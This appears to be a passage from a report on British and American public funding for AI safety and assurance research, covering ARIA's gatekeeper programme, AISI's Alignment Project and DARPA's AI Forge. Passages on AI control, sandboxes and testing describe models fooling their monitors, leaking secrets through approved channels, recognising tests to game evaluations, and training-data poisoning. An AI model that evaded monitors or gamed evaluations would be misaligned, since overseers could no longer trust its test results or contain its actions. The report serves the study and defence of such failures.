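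The director, David Dalrymple, was a software engineer from outside aerospace and defence who had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024) argued that the usual tests cannot show that an AI system is safe. Evaluators count a model's bad answers to a finite set of questions, and red-teamers, who are skilled users trying to provoke bad behaviour, can't try everything either. These tests can prove that a problem exists, but a clean result is weak evidence about questions that nobody asked. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold for every plausible starting condition, tested or not.

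Dalrymple compared the plan to HACMS, DARPA's programme on provably secure vehicles, but told TNW that proofs can rule out vulnerabilities only under assumptions about what an attacker can do to the physical system. HACMS's own Red Team had reached a similar view. The comparison was still loose in 2024, because HACMS had proved properties of code, whereas Dalrymple wanted proofs about what an AI system would do to the world around it.

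In May 2024 Dalrymple and 16 co-authors published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes a family of methods built from a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. At least four of them were known for work on verification. Clark Barrett had co-written Reluplex, Sanjit Seshia had co-written the study of Boeing's taxiing network, Jeannette Wing had written *Trustworthy AI*, and Alessandro Abate works at Oxford on verification and control. Their co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had both spent years warning about advanced AI. Seshia's group had also worked on Assured Autonomy, so some DARPA-funded work reached ARIA through the people who did it. But the verification researchers had been proving things about software long before that programme, and the worry about very capable AI came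 from the others.

### How a gatekeeper would work

A gatekeeper lets another AI system act only when that system has passed a safety check. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to order one of its drugs.

The hospital first needs a world model, a mathematical description of the surroundings the AI will act in. In a very simple model, the AI's orders and the patients' needs together raise the stock by one box on 60 per cent of days and lower it by one box on the other 40 per cent, and the store never fills up.

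The next step is the specification, which might require that the hospital's chance of ever running out stays below 1 in 1,000. Dalrymple's own example limits only the harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. If a factory fire would have emptied the shelves anyway, the shortage does not count against the AI.

The verifier then has to establish that the AI meets the specification in the world model. Simulating thousands of possible years would give an estimate. A proof certificate gives a guarantee, and it is a piece of evidence that a short, simple program can check. Here the certificate could be a formula that gives the hospital a danger score when n boxes are left:

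V(n) = (2/3)ⁿ

The checker has to confirm that the score is never negative, that it equals 1 when the shelf is empty, and that its average value tomorrow equals its value today. The last is true because 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1. The average score at any later date is therefore no higher than the starting score. Futures in which the hospital has run out have a score of 1, and no future has a negative score, so the average is at least the probability of running out. That probability therefore cannot exceed the starting score. With 18 boxes the starting score is about 0.0007, so the AI passes. With 17 it is just over 0.001, so the checker rejects it.

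Finding such a formula for a real system can take an enormous search, and Dalrymple wanted AI to do the searching. Nobody has to trust the AI or know how it found the formula, because the checker catches a bad one. Sha's wrapper for the fast sorting program likewise separated producing an answer from checking it. Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham has an ARIA project on certificates of this type, which mathematicians call supermartingales.

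The last part is a fallback. Dalrymple's thesis called for a "backup" policy that takes over when verification of the main one fails. In the hospital, this could be a pharmacist's fixed rule to place an emergency order whenever fewer than 30 boxes remain. This is the Simplex architecture with a proof checker as the decision module, and it has a familiar drawback. A gatekeeper that repeats the check every day will switch to the backup as soon as the stock drops to 17, so a hospital that starts with 18 boxes has a 40 per cent chance of switching from the AI to the pharmacist's rule on the first day.

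Frontier models, the most capable ones, are far too large for present verifiers. Dalrymple proposed that engineers instead adapt one into a smaller network that is easier to prove things about, or check each of its proposed actions while it runs. After public comments on his first draft, he also relaxed the standard of proof and agreed to fund methods that only estimate the probability of harm, provided that the estimate becomes correct as computing time grows and the training includes a search for worst cases. This makes the idea more practical, but a hospital would then rely on an estimate that might still be wrong when it was needed.

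### Three areas and the objections behind them

Dalrymple planned each part of the programme as an answer to a sceptic:

| Area in 2024 | What the sceptic claims | What would answer it | What ARIA did by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | Tools that let experts who are not mathematicians model a power grid or an epidemic, with a checker for proofs about it | Renamed it Tooling and gave it more money |
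| Machine learning | Provably safe AI would be too expensive to compete | A learned controller that beats uncertified ones in a simulation, with proven safety limits | Cancelled it |
| Applications | Nobody would use it | An organisation that runs such a system in earnest | Turned it towards cybersecurity |

The scaffolding has to let separate models fit together. Dalrymple gave the example of a lockdown, which changes the demand for electricity, so a model of an epidemic must connect to a model of the grid even if different people built them in different mathematical languages. He turned to category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also lists 22 theory projects, whose titles show how far this moved the programme from aerospace. Nine use terms from category theory, and eight concern specifying, verifying or certifying programs,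 protocols or AI systems. The other five include two on models of events that happen in parallel and one, Vanessa Kosoy's, from alignment research. No title mentions control theory, though several projects, including Abate's, use mathematics that control engineers would recognise.

Neema had assigned a technical area to companies with vehicles, whereas Dalrymple gave small early grants to teams that would find out what industries needed. University of Oxford (2025) announced one of these grants, under which Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker would analyse automated business processes with PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a mathematical model. HASH, a start-up, interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of how the drugs move. ARIA also asked economists, lawyers and social scientists to work out who should decide which risks are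 acceptable. None of the DARPA calls described so far had made that question a technical area.

### Can anyone specify the world?

The main objection to the gatekeeper is that no model of the world, or definition of human harm, is good enough to support a proof. For example, if the hospital's stock really rises on 55 per cent of days instead of 60, the chance of running out from 18 boxes is 2.7 per cent, or 27 times the limit, but the certificate is still valid and the checker still accepts it.

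Dalrymple's answer begins with letting engineers express uncertainty in the model by giving a range instead of a single number. If they know only that the stock rises on at least 55 per cent of days, the certificate (9/11)ⁿ holds for every value in that range, even if the true figure changes from day to day. The hospital then needs 35 boxes instead of 18 to keep its guarantee.

A range helps only if it contains the true value. If the drug's main factory closes and the stock then rises on only 45 per cent of days, the hospital will eventually run out, however many boxes it has. Proof cannot solve this problem. Dalrymple therefore wanted monitors that compare incoming data with the model, so that somebody learns of the closure while there is still stock. He also wanted people to audit every model, and AI assistants to help experts write models too detailed to write by hand.

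He also narrowed the problem. The programme would look for uses where scientists already understand the system and can measure and predict it, so the difficulty comes mostly from the number of parts. An electricity grid fits this description, unlike the behaviour of a crowd. These conditions make the reply much stronger for grids, drug deliveries and aircraft, but they help little with a general chatbot, whose users might ask about anything.

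Harm is harder to define than a shortage, which an engineer can find by counting boxes. People disagree about whether a treatment that is safer on average but worse for a minority counts as harmful. ARIA's social scientists were to design ways for the people affected to settle such questions, which would make a specification more legitimate but not complete. Evidence from the defence programmes, such as the HACMS ground vehicle with the wrong braking figure, supports the critics' view of where failures come from.

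Dalrymple's further answer for general AI was political. If gatekeepers worked well enough, countries and companies might agree to use powerful AI only inside them, so nobody would have to specify everything a chatbot could do. He modelled this as a game. He guessed that decision-makers thought the approach would take 30 years and deliver 3 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI, which would give them no reason to cooperate. A successful programme might move those beliefs to 13 years and 6 per cent, making cooperation a rational choice for each player if the others joined too. The numbers were illustrations, and the argument comes from debates about AI governance, not from Assured Autonomy, which contains nothing like it.

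### The turn to software

In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning area just before applications were due to close. It had planned to give one non-profit organisation £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to build the AI that would write models and find proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that four or five frontier models in a row had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected companies to develop most of these abilities anyway. He thought he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and its chief executive agreed in a single call, whereas an NSF programme officer could hardly have cancelled so much of a programme that way.

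ARIA then changed the programme's applications, dropping a planned call for physical systems such as grids and supply chains, though the early projects could finish. The programme had meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA said it dropped the call because progress had proved this hypothesis wrong.

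Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. She had helped run the programme since before it began and had a background in complex systems, philosophy of science and political theory. ARIA said the first applications would probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Ammann gives two reasons for the change in the programme in its new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). AI had advanced faster than the first thesis assumed, so ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

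The same month, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, offered £20 million for verified software that is important to security. ARIA argued that software suits proof because an attacker on a network can only send bits to it, so engineers can describe everything the attacker might do. They could not do this for a city. The argument leaves out phishing, badly configured systems and tampering with suppliers. ARIA estimates that attacks within its narrower definition account for 30 to 40 per cent of cyberattack costs, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the losses.

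Work in this area largely avoids the objection about specifying the world. ARIA gave different reasons for the move, mainly that the threat was urgent and that results come faster in computing. Ammann still hopes to return to physical systems as the tools improve, but for now the programme is closer to HACMS than to Dalrymple's original plan.

The remaining problem is the amount of labour verification takes. ARIA's call puts the effort of verifying the seL4 kernel at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, a higher count than Fisher and colleagues gave. At that rate, three people would verify about 120 lines in six weeks. ARIA expects teams of two to four people to do useful work in that time, so AI would have to supply nearly all the labour. The call cites a benchmark in which language models wrote verified programs for 82 per cent of specifications in one programming language, 44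 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. These figures are encouraging for short problems with existing specifications, but production software is longer and its specification must also be written.

Each project repeats an eight-week cycle. A "blue team" builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for one, and then the blue team reviews the results and picks a harder target. HACMS ran the same kind of contest once every 18 months. ARIA says it hires attackers because a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may omit real attacks. It has since chosen eight projects worth £22 million, whose targets range from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The projects have until late 2027 to show results.

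Safeguarded AI is the clearest case so far of a defence result influencing a civilian funder's choice. Dalrymple, Ammann and the 2026 call all cite HACMS as proof that verified software can withstand skilled attackers, and the call uses it to justify the spending. ARIA also hired HACMS's founder, Kathleen Fisher, as chief executive. Her appointment cannot explain the whole change, because Dalrymple had been citing HACMS since 2024 and in November 2025, before she started, he named a verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration. The timing suggests that ARIA's interest in the work was at least as much a cause of her appointment as a result of it.

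### What the Alignment Project asked for

AISI, known as the AI Safety Institute until 2025, studies the risks of the most advanced models and tests them. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total was £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth, which is close to Open Philanthropy's share of the NSF's programme. ARIA also backs the project.

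AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions: how to stop an AI system from doing dangerous things even if it tries to, and how to build one that does not try. The NSF had asked applicants to state a safety property and the conditions it depends on. Researchers can work on AISI's questions without stating either, which leaves room for those still trying to find out what a safe model would look like.

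The agenda is arranged by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental, so that a specialist can go straight to the problems in a familiar field. These are its main areas and the nearest relative of each in the defence programmes:

| Kind of research | Areas in the agenda | Nearest relative in defence research |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of computing | Computational complexity, information theory, cryptography | Proofs that are easier to check than to find |
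| Statistics and learning | Probabilistic methods, learning theory, guarantees for reinforcement learning | Assured Autonomy's work on learned controllers |
| People and incentives | Economics, game theory, cognitive science | The user studies in DARPA's XAI |
| Experiments on AI models | Interpretability, benchmarks, further training of finished models, AI control | Trojan detection and red teams |

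No area takes its name from control theory or formal verification. The term "AI control" does not come from control theory either. The Alignment Project uses it for practical techniques, such as restricting what a model can do and having other models oversee it. In a typical arrangement, a weaker model that the developer trusts reads the work of a stronger, untrusted model and flags anything suspicious to a person. The design is very like Simplex, with the large difference that the stronger model might be trying to fool its monitor, whereas the risk with Sha's complex controller was bugs. HACMS also assumed a hostile opponent, but its barrier was a formally verified kernel, while the barrier here is another neural network.

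AISI chose areas that it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". It also admitted that the list reflected the interests of its staff, with many questions about debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge who knows less than either. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had proposed the method with colleagues at OpenAI in 2018.

Suppose an AI claims that 1,024 invoices add up to a certain total, and a judge has time to look at only one invoice. A rival AI says the total is wrong. The first AI must then give a subtotal for each half of the pile, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to the claimed total. If the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false too, so the rival points to it and the first AI has to split that half. After ten splits they reach a single invoice, which the judge reads. An honest rival can always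 expose a false total this way, and the judge only has to check ten sums and read one invoice.

Debate and proof certificates both have roots in computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. Unlike a certificate, which is either valid or invalid, a debate works only if the rival is able and willing to point out the error. The method also needs questions that can be split cleanly into parts. It is much less clear how to split the claim that a medical plan is wise, and some of AISI's research questions concern such cases.

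### Sixty grants

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then judged the full proposals, and 60 won grants, about one in 13 of the original applications. The process combines the NSF's open competition with some of DARPA's practice of shaping projects before funding them. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, less than a fifth of what ARIA's call offered each blue team.

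AISI describes the winners as coming from mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. It highlights three projects:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, with colleagues, are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember and what it should deliberately forget.
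- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who both trained in physics, are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. Developers might then predict what kind of model they will get.

Of the three projects, LawZero's checker is the closest to a gatekeeper, though it weighs arguments in words and does not check proofs. None of the three comes from control theory or formal verification, but they were picked from 60 to show variety, so the others may include such work. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* names Zico Kolter, who helped to develop the methods in the verifier α,β-CROWN, as an AISI adviser. Still, the fields AISI lists would be unusual in a DARPA call on autonomous vehicles, and seven of the NSF's first 11 projects would not fit easily into AISI's programme.

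DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* said a second round was due in the summer of 2026. But by August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI did not explain why. Lack of money seems an unlikely reason in the long run, because CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reported in October that the institute would receive an extra £120 million. The report does not say how much, if any, will go to outside researchers. The Alignment Project has so far had only one round of grants, which may not be enough to sustain a field.

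### What AISI took from the engineers

AISI borrowed more from safety engineering in how it argues about risk than in whom it funds. It took the safety case from that field, another name for the assurance case that Neema described to DARPA's bidders.

Britain had made these cases a legal duty long before DARPA's programme. In July 1988 gas escaped and caught fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded in 1990 that operators should have to identify their own hazards and show a regulator how they controlled them, because inspecting platforms against detailed rules was not enough. Regulations of 1992 required every offshore installation to have a safety case that the regulator had accepted. Nuclear sites already worked in a similar way, railways followed, and the Ministry of Defence wrote the idea into its standard for military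 equipment.

In August 2024, when AISI announced its work on safety cases, Irving defined one as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting for training or use. This is almost the same as the ministry's definition. In November, AISI staff and outside colleagues published a template for one kind of safety case. It uses claims, arguments and evidence, a notation from Adelard, a London safety consultancy. The shared concept is therefore little evidence that DARPA influenced AISI, since both took it from an older engineering practice that was already established in Britain.

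The template covers an "inability" argument about hacking, whose main claim is that releasing a model will not add an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways the model might help an attacker, chooses a test for each, and shows that the model fails the tests even when skilled people try to get it to pass. A critic can then quickly spot a missing test, for example if the developer has tested whether the model can write malicious code but not whether it can find a flaw in existing code.

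An argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability no longer holds once the model gains that ability. According to ARIA's 2026 call, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A developer could not base a safety case for such a model on its inability to find flaws. The case would have to rest on safeguards or on evidence that the model would not try to do harm, and getting that evidence is an alignment problem.

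AISI researchers sketched a safety case in May 2025 for an AI system that does research inside the company that made it. The sketch relied on four claims: that training has made the system good at debate, that a system good at debate is mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that its job can tolerate a few errors. Few people would accept the first three without much more evidence, and the researchers presented the sketch largely as a way to find out which evidence was missing. Several of the debate questions in the Alignment Project's agenda concern that evidence. Safety cases, a form of argument from engineering, thus influenced what AISI paid mathematicians and computer scientists to study.

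British experience also shows how a safety case can go wrong. In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. An AI company that writes the safety case for its own product is also tempted to assume the product is safe, and it has a much shorter record to support that assumption.

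## 2025 and 2026: AI Forge and a defence agency as lead funder

Britain gave the money for this kind of research to civilian bodies. In the United States, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommends that a defence agency, DARPA, lead a technology programme on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, together with the NSF and CAISI. The recommendation, as DARPA's *AI Forge* quotes it, is one sentence in a plan that ranges from school lessons to export controls.

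The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the standards agency NIST. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing, the Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and told it to evaluate AI models for risks to national security, including cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

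Before the plan appeared, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group in Washington, urged the White House to make AI assurance and security one of the plan's research priorities. The federation gave a DARPA office as an example of a body that should explain how it could help.

DARPA had already funded research on two of the three subjects, through XAI (explanation) and GARD (defence against deception). The third, AI control, came from AI safety researchers. DARPA defines it more broadly than Britain's Alignment Project does, as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to the definition of alignment.

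### A workshop, a report and one-year projects

DARPA and the NSF call the resulting programme AI Forge. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, which DARPA's report does not name, and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. On 1 June DARPA published 15 research challenges based largely on the workshop, five for each subject. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the agency will revise the challenges every six months.

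The same day, DARPA asked universities to describe what they could offer. Its request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), described projects that would run for up to a year and cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more. Each university could submit one response, which a senior administrator had to approve. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

The first cycle had a lower ceiling of $1.5 million per project, excluding computing, according to *About AI Forge* on the website that GovSignals runs for the programme. The NSF's largest grants for safe learning systems had the same limit, but researchers could spread the money over four years. AI Forge's one-year projects leave little time to recruit and train doctoral students, so they suit groups that already have staff and a method that nearly works. DARPA also asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being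 selected.

Riverside Research, which administers the forum, collects proposals of up to five pages. A governing council picks some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day, then chooses the winners, who demonstrate their results to the council a year later.

Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, on one challenge. A university with strong groups in both control theory and interpretability has to choose between them before the council sees either proposal. University administrators therefore partly decide which disciplines are funded, and they may favour whichever group they think is most likely to win.

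Only American universities and military academies can lead a project. Companies such as Collins Aerospace, HRL and Galois, which did much of the work in Assured Autonomy, can take part only as partners. The rules also exclude staff of federally funded research centres, such as the Software Engineering Institute, where Sha worked on Simplex. These rules move the work away from the aerospace industry, whichever challenges the universities choose.

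The total budget is less certain. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reprints an announcement from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The announcement lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" among the subjects of an agreement with the NSF, but gives no funder or time period. The amount is twice what the NSF planned to spend on safe learning systems, and would fund at most 26 projects at the first cycle's maximum award.

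### What the challenges share with earlier programmes

All 15 challenges are research aims, and DARPA has not claimed that anyone has met them. The table gives the closest earlier work for each.

| Subject | What DARPA wants | Closest earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find which parts inside a model cause its decisions | Machine learning research on models' inner workings |
| Interpretability | Trace a failure back through a long series of events without looking inside the model | XAI's methods that observe a model from outside |
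| Interpretability | Produce explanations automatically and check them | XAI |
| Interpretability | Explain why an AI agent took a series of actions | Machine learning research on models' inner workings |
| Interpretability | Judge scientific results that are too hard for experts to check | Alignment research on oversight, such as debate |
| Control | Build models that follow the operator's intent and ask when unsure | Alignment research on unintended goals |
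| Control | Record where every part of an AI system came from | Software security, and TrojAI's advice to buyers |
| Control | Confine agents in secure sandboxes | HACMS |
| Control | Correct an agent while it is running | Runtime assurance |
| Control | Test agents in ways that predict how they will behave in use | Assurance cases, AIQ and alignment research |
| Robustness | Withstand tampered training data | TrojAI |
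| Robustness | Defend against attackers who adapt | GARD |
| Robustness | Keep a group of agents working when some are compromised | Research on computer networks with faulty members |
| Robustness | Protect systems that keep learning in use | Assured Autonomy and TrojAI |
| Robustness | Measure robustness in a way that officials can trust | GARD's shared tests |

Ten of the 15 closely resemble work in an earlier defence programme. Only four of those (sandboxes, correction, predictive tests and continued learning) come mainly from the engineering work on verified software and assurance. The other six are closer to the programmes on explanation, attack and measurement.

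The resemblance to runtime assurance is clearest in the challenge on correcting agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Suppose an agent is moving personnel records to a new database, and a monitor detects that it has started deleting the originals before copying them. DARPA suggests three kinds of automatic response: changing the agent's instructions, withdrawing its permission to use a tool, and activation steering. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal numbers to push it towards some behaviour, such as asking before it deletes.

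A car's filter can calculate how close the car is to a crash from its distance and speed. Nobody has a similar formula for how close an agent is to disobeying, so the monitor has to estimate this from the agent's behaviour. The fallback is also more complicated than braking. Halting an agent halfway through moving records between two databases would leave the records split between them, which may be worse than letting it finish. DARPA wants methods to pause an agent or return it to its intended path without disrupting the mission, but an engineer would first have to show which of the two is safe at each point.

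The sandbox challenge is closer to HACMS. DARPA wants designs that are "provably secure-by-construction" and that assume the agent inside may not be trustworthy, as the aircraft team assumed that attackers controlled the camera program. But the camera program could do its job without sending commands to the flight controls, whereas an agent is useful only if it can act on the outside world. A verified kernel can guarantee that the agent sends nothing except through an approved email program, but the agent can still put a secret in an email sent through that program.

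DARPA therefore also wants limits on where information can flow. One strict rule would treat everything an agent writes as secret once it has read a secret file. An engineer could prove that this rule prevents leaks through email, but it would also stop the agent from sending anyone an unclassified weather report.

If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and each check takes two seconds, checking every action adds 33 minutes. DARPA suggests checking only high-stakes actions in advance and auditing the rest afterwards. If 20 of the 1,000 are high-stakes, the advance checks take 40 seconds. If auditors then sample 5 per cent of the others, they have a 92 per cent chance of catching an agent that breaks a rule 50 times, but only a 5 per cent chance of catching one that breaks it once. The design therefore works only if engineers correctly identify the actions that can do serious harm even when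 taken only once.

Systems that keep learning were already the hardest case for Assured Autonomy. In AI Forge, DARPA holds that the military benefits of such learning outweigh its risks, and asks researchers to make it secure against an enemy who feeds the system false data. Rejecting any update that changes the system too much would not stop a gradual attack. If the limit is 1 per cent a day, an attacker who raises an alarm's threshold by 0.5 per cent a day stays within the limit but raises the threshold by 65 per cent in 100 days. Researchers would also need to compare the system with a much older version of itself, and then decide whether real changes in the world or the enemy's false data caused the difference.

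Tampering with the original training data is a related danger. DARPA thinks that guaranteeing the integrity of data collected from the whole internet is probably impossible, and asks for proven limits on how much a few bad files can change a model. One way to get such a limit is to split the data into 50 parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. Each bad file can then affect only one model. If 40 models judge a message harmless and 10 judge it dangerous, an attacker has to corrupt at least 15 to produce a tie, so 14 bad files cannot change the answer. But each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data, which would make a language model much worse, so the challenge is to get a useful limit without losing too much performance.

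### What came from machine learning and alignment

The interpretability challenges put more emphasis on causes than XAI did. For example, researchers might find that one internal unit of a model that approves or refuses travel requests is active in 95 of 100 refusals, so the unit seems to explain them. To test this, they switch off only that unit and rerun the same 100 requests. If the model still refuses 97, the unit's activity accompanies refusals but does little to cause them. If switching off a different unit turns 88 of the refusals into approvals, that unit helps cause them. DARPA wants operators to be able to use this knowledge to predict what a model will do under stress. XAI's methods mostly showed what a model responds to, but not how it will combine those things in a new situation.

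DARPA's challenge on steerable models uses two terms from alignment research. Goal misspecification means that the training objective did not capture what people wanted. Goal misgeneralisation usually means that a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, like the warehouse robot that carries every parcel to the canteen. DARPA describes it more loosely, as a learned capability that fails catastrophically in a new situation, which also fits a camera network that fails in heavy rain. Researchers working on either kind of failure could therefore respond to the challenge.

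This challenge also departs most clearly from the engineering tradition. DARPA says that preventing such failures requires more than "external wrappers and brittle system-level guardrails", and that researchers have to make the model itself more reliable. Sha's decision module, the F-16's collision avoidance system and the seL4 kernel are all external to the systems they contain. In AI Forge, DARPA still wants sandboxes and monitors, but as one layer of protection alongside the model's own behaviour.

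DARPA wants a model to recognise when it is unsure and to stop and ask. An engineer could write a rule that tells the model to ask if the probability of a mistake, multiplied by the time needed to repair it, is greater than the time a question takes. Suppose a mistake would take 1,000 minutes to repair and a question takes 5. If the model estimates a 2 per cent chance of a mistake, the expected loss is 20 minutes, so it should ask. If the true chance is 2 per cent but the model estimates 0.2 per cent, it calculates an expected loss of only 2 minutes and continues without asking. The rule is easy to verify, so the difficulty again lies in verifying the trained model's estimate.

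Models that recognise tests cause a different problem for assurance. DARPA warns that capable agents can learn that they are in a test environment and "game" the evaluation. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests, evaluators will measure a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, which is 20 times too low. More tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Engineers in Assured Autonomy worried that the weather would differ between testing and use, but testing itself did not affect the weather.

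As a remedy, DARPA proposes making tests more realistic and disrupting them while the agent works, with attackers who look for deception and for goals that drift over time. It wants the results to feed into a "broader assurance case" that also draws on interpretability, monitoring and containment. Assurance cases come from safety engineering, and much of the evidence for this one would come from alignment research. AISI's sketch of a safety case for an AI researcher combined the two in the same way a year earlier.

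### The second cycle, and the return of assurance

By November 2026 the forum's website listed a new set of challenges. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges instead of 15, and a fourth subject, AI Assurance, alongside the original three. It also uses a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

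| Subject | Second-cycle challenges |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predict emerging failures; establish what caused them |
| Control | Enforce limits on what agents may do; verify that they stay steerable when objectives change; control AI systems that do research by themselves |
| Robustness | Keep a mission going against adversaries who adapt; keep AI secure and available after an attack |
| Assurance | Verify scientific results beyond human expertise; maintain "defensible mission assurance over time" |

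The challenge on scientific results moved from interpretability to assurance. AI systems that do research by themselves now have their own challenge in the control category, whereas in June DARPA had mentioned them mainly as an example of what a sandbox should contain.

The last challenge in the table is very close to Assured Autonomy's continual assurance. GovSignals summarises the aim as justifying continued trust in a system "for a particular mission as conditions change". The difference is in what can change. Suppose the Army uses a language model to pick out urgent reports from helicopter mechanics, and its assurance case rests on three pieces of evidence:

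- Tests showed that the model misses fewer than one urgent report in 200.
- A proof shows that the sandbox prevents the model from altering any report.
- All the test reports came from two types of helicopter.

If a third type of helicopter arrives, a monitor can detect the unfamiliar name and lower confidence, as Neema's unmanned ship would in fog. If the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, the proof about the sandbox still holds, but the earlier tests no longer apply. Nothing in the reports would reveal the change, so someone has to record which version is running. The June challenge on provenance was about keeping such records, so that an official can find out what has changed since the last approval.

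DARPA coined the earlier term, so its return to the idea is some evidence that the engineering tradition still influences the agency. But AISI and others had been writing safety cases for AI models since 2024, and anyone who uses such a case for a product that changes every few months will soon need a way to keep it current. The subject could have returned to the list for that reason, even if nobody involved remembered Assured Autonomy.

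The awards would be better evidence, but DARPA does not appear to have announced any from the first cycle. That cycle had closed by late August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, and the website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. These included 12 of the 15 universities that had shared the NSF's first round of awards for safe learning systems, as well as Vanderbilt, Purdue and Carnegie Mellon. Their participation is weak evidence of which disciplines are involved, because all of these universities have both control engineers and machine learning researchers.

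### CLARA and the logic tradition

DARPA also funds work on trustworthy AI outside AI Forge. Its programme on Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), which took proposals until April 2026, aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a program derives conclusions from explicit facts and rules. *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, published by Military & Aerospace Electronics, names Benjamin Grosof as the programme's manager and reports the agency's argument that machine learning offers only weak assurance because it is hard to explain.

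For example, a trained network estimates from a photograph that there is a 90 per cent chance that a truck is carrying fuel and an 80 per cent chance that the bridge ahead is damaged. A written rule forbids fuel trucks from crossing damaged bridges. The reasoning program concludes that the truck should stop, and can list the two facts and the rule it used. An officer who sees that the "damage" is only a shadow can correct that fact and rerun the program. If a network were trained to answer "stop" or "go" directly, the officer would have no separate fact to correct.

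The program also has to calculate the probability that its conclusion is right. If the network's two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. But both came from the same photograph, and blur could have affected both, so the true figure could be anywhere from 70 to 80 per cent. This range widens quickly as arguments get longer. For a conclusion that needs ten facts, each 95 per cent certain, it runs from 50 to 95 per cent.

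Reasoning programs also slow down as problems grow, since 30 uncertain yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations. DARPA acknowledges that existing systems of this kind give only preliminary hope and work on a limited range of problems. CLARA therefore has one technical area for the theory, including guarantees of verifiability and speed, and another for a software library that lets engineers combine the parts, and no organisation can win both. Teams must release their software openly and show that their models adapt to unfamiliar data after a little extra training or manual editing.

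CLARA continues a line of research that included ANSR, Neema's successor to Assured Autonomy. It draws on a somewhat different branch of logic from the proofs in HACMS. Those proofs showed that a finished program obeyed its specification, whereas a CLARA system would use logic to reach its answers. Each step can be checked in both approaches, but both depend on facts or assumptions that logic cannot supply, such as whether the bridge is damaged.

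Other defence money supports the same approach. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million project, led from Rutgers University, to combine information theory with rule-based reasoning. The researchers will test their software on examples including autonomous systems and emergency response.

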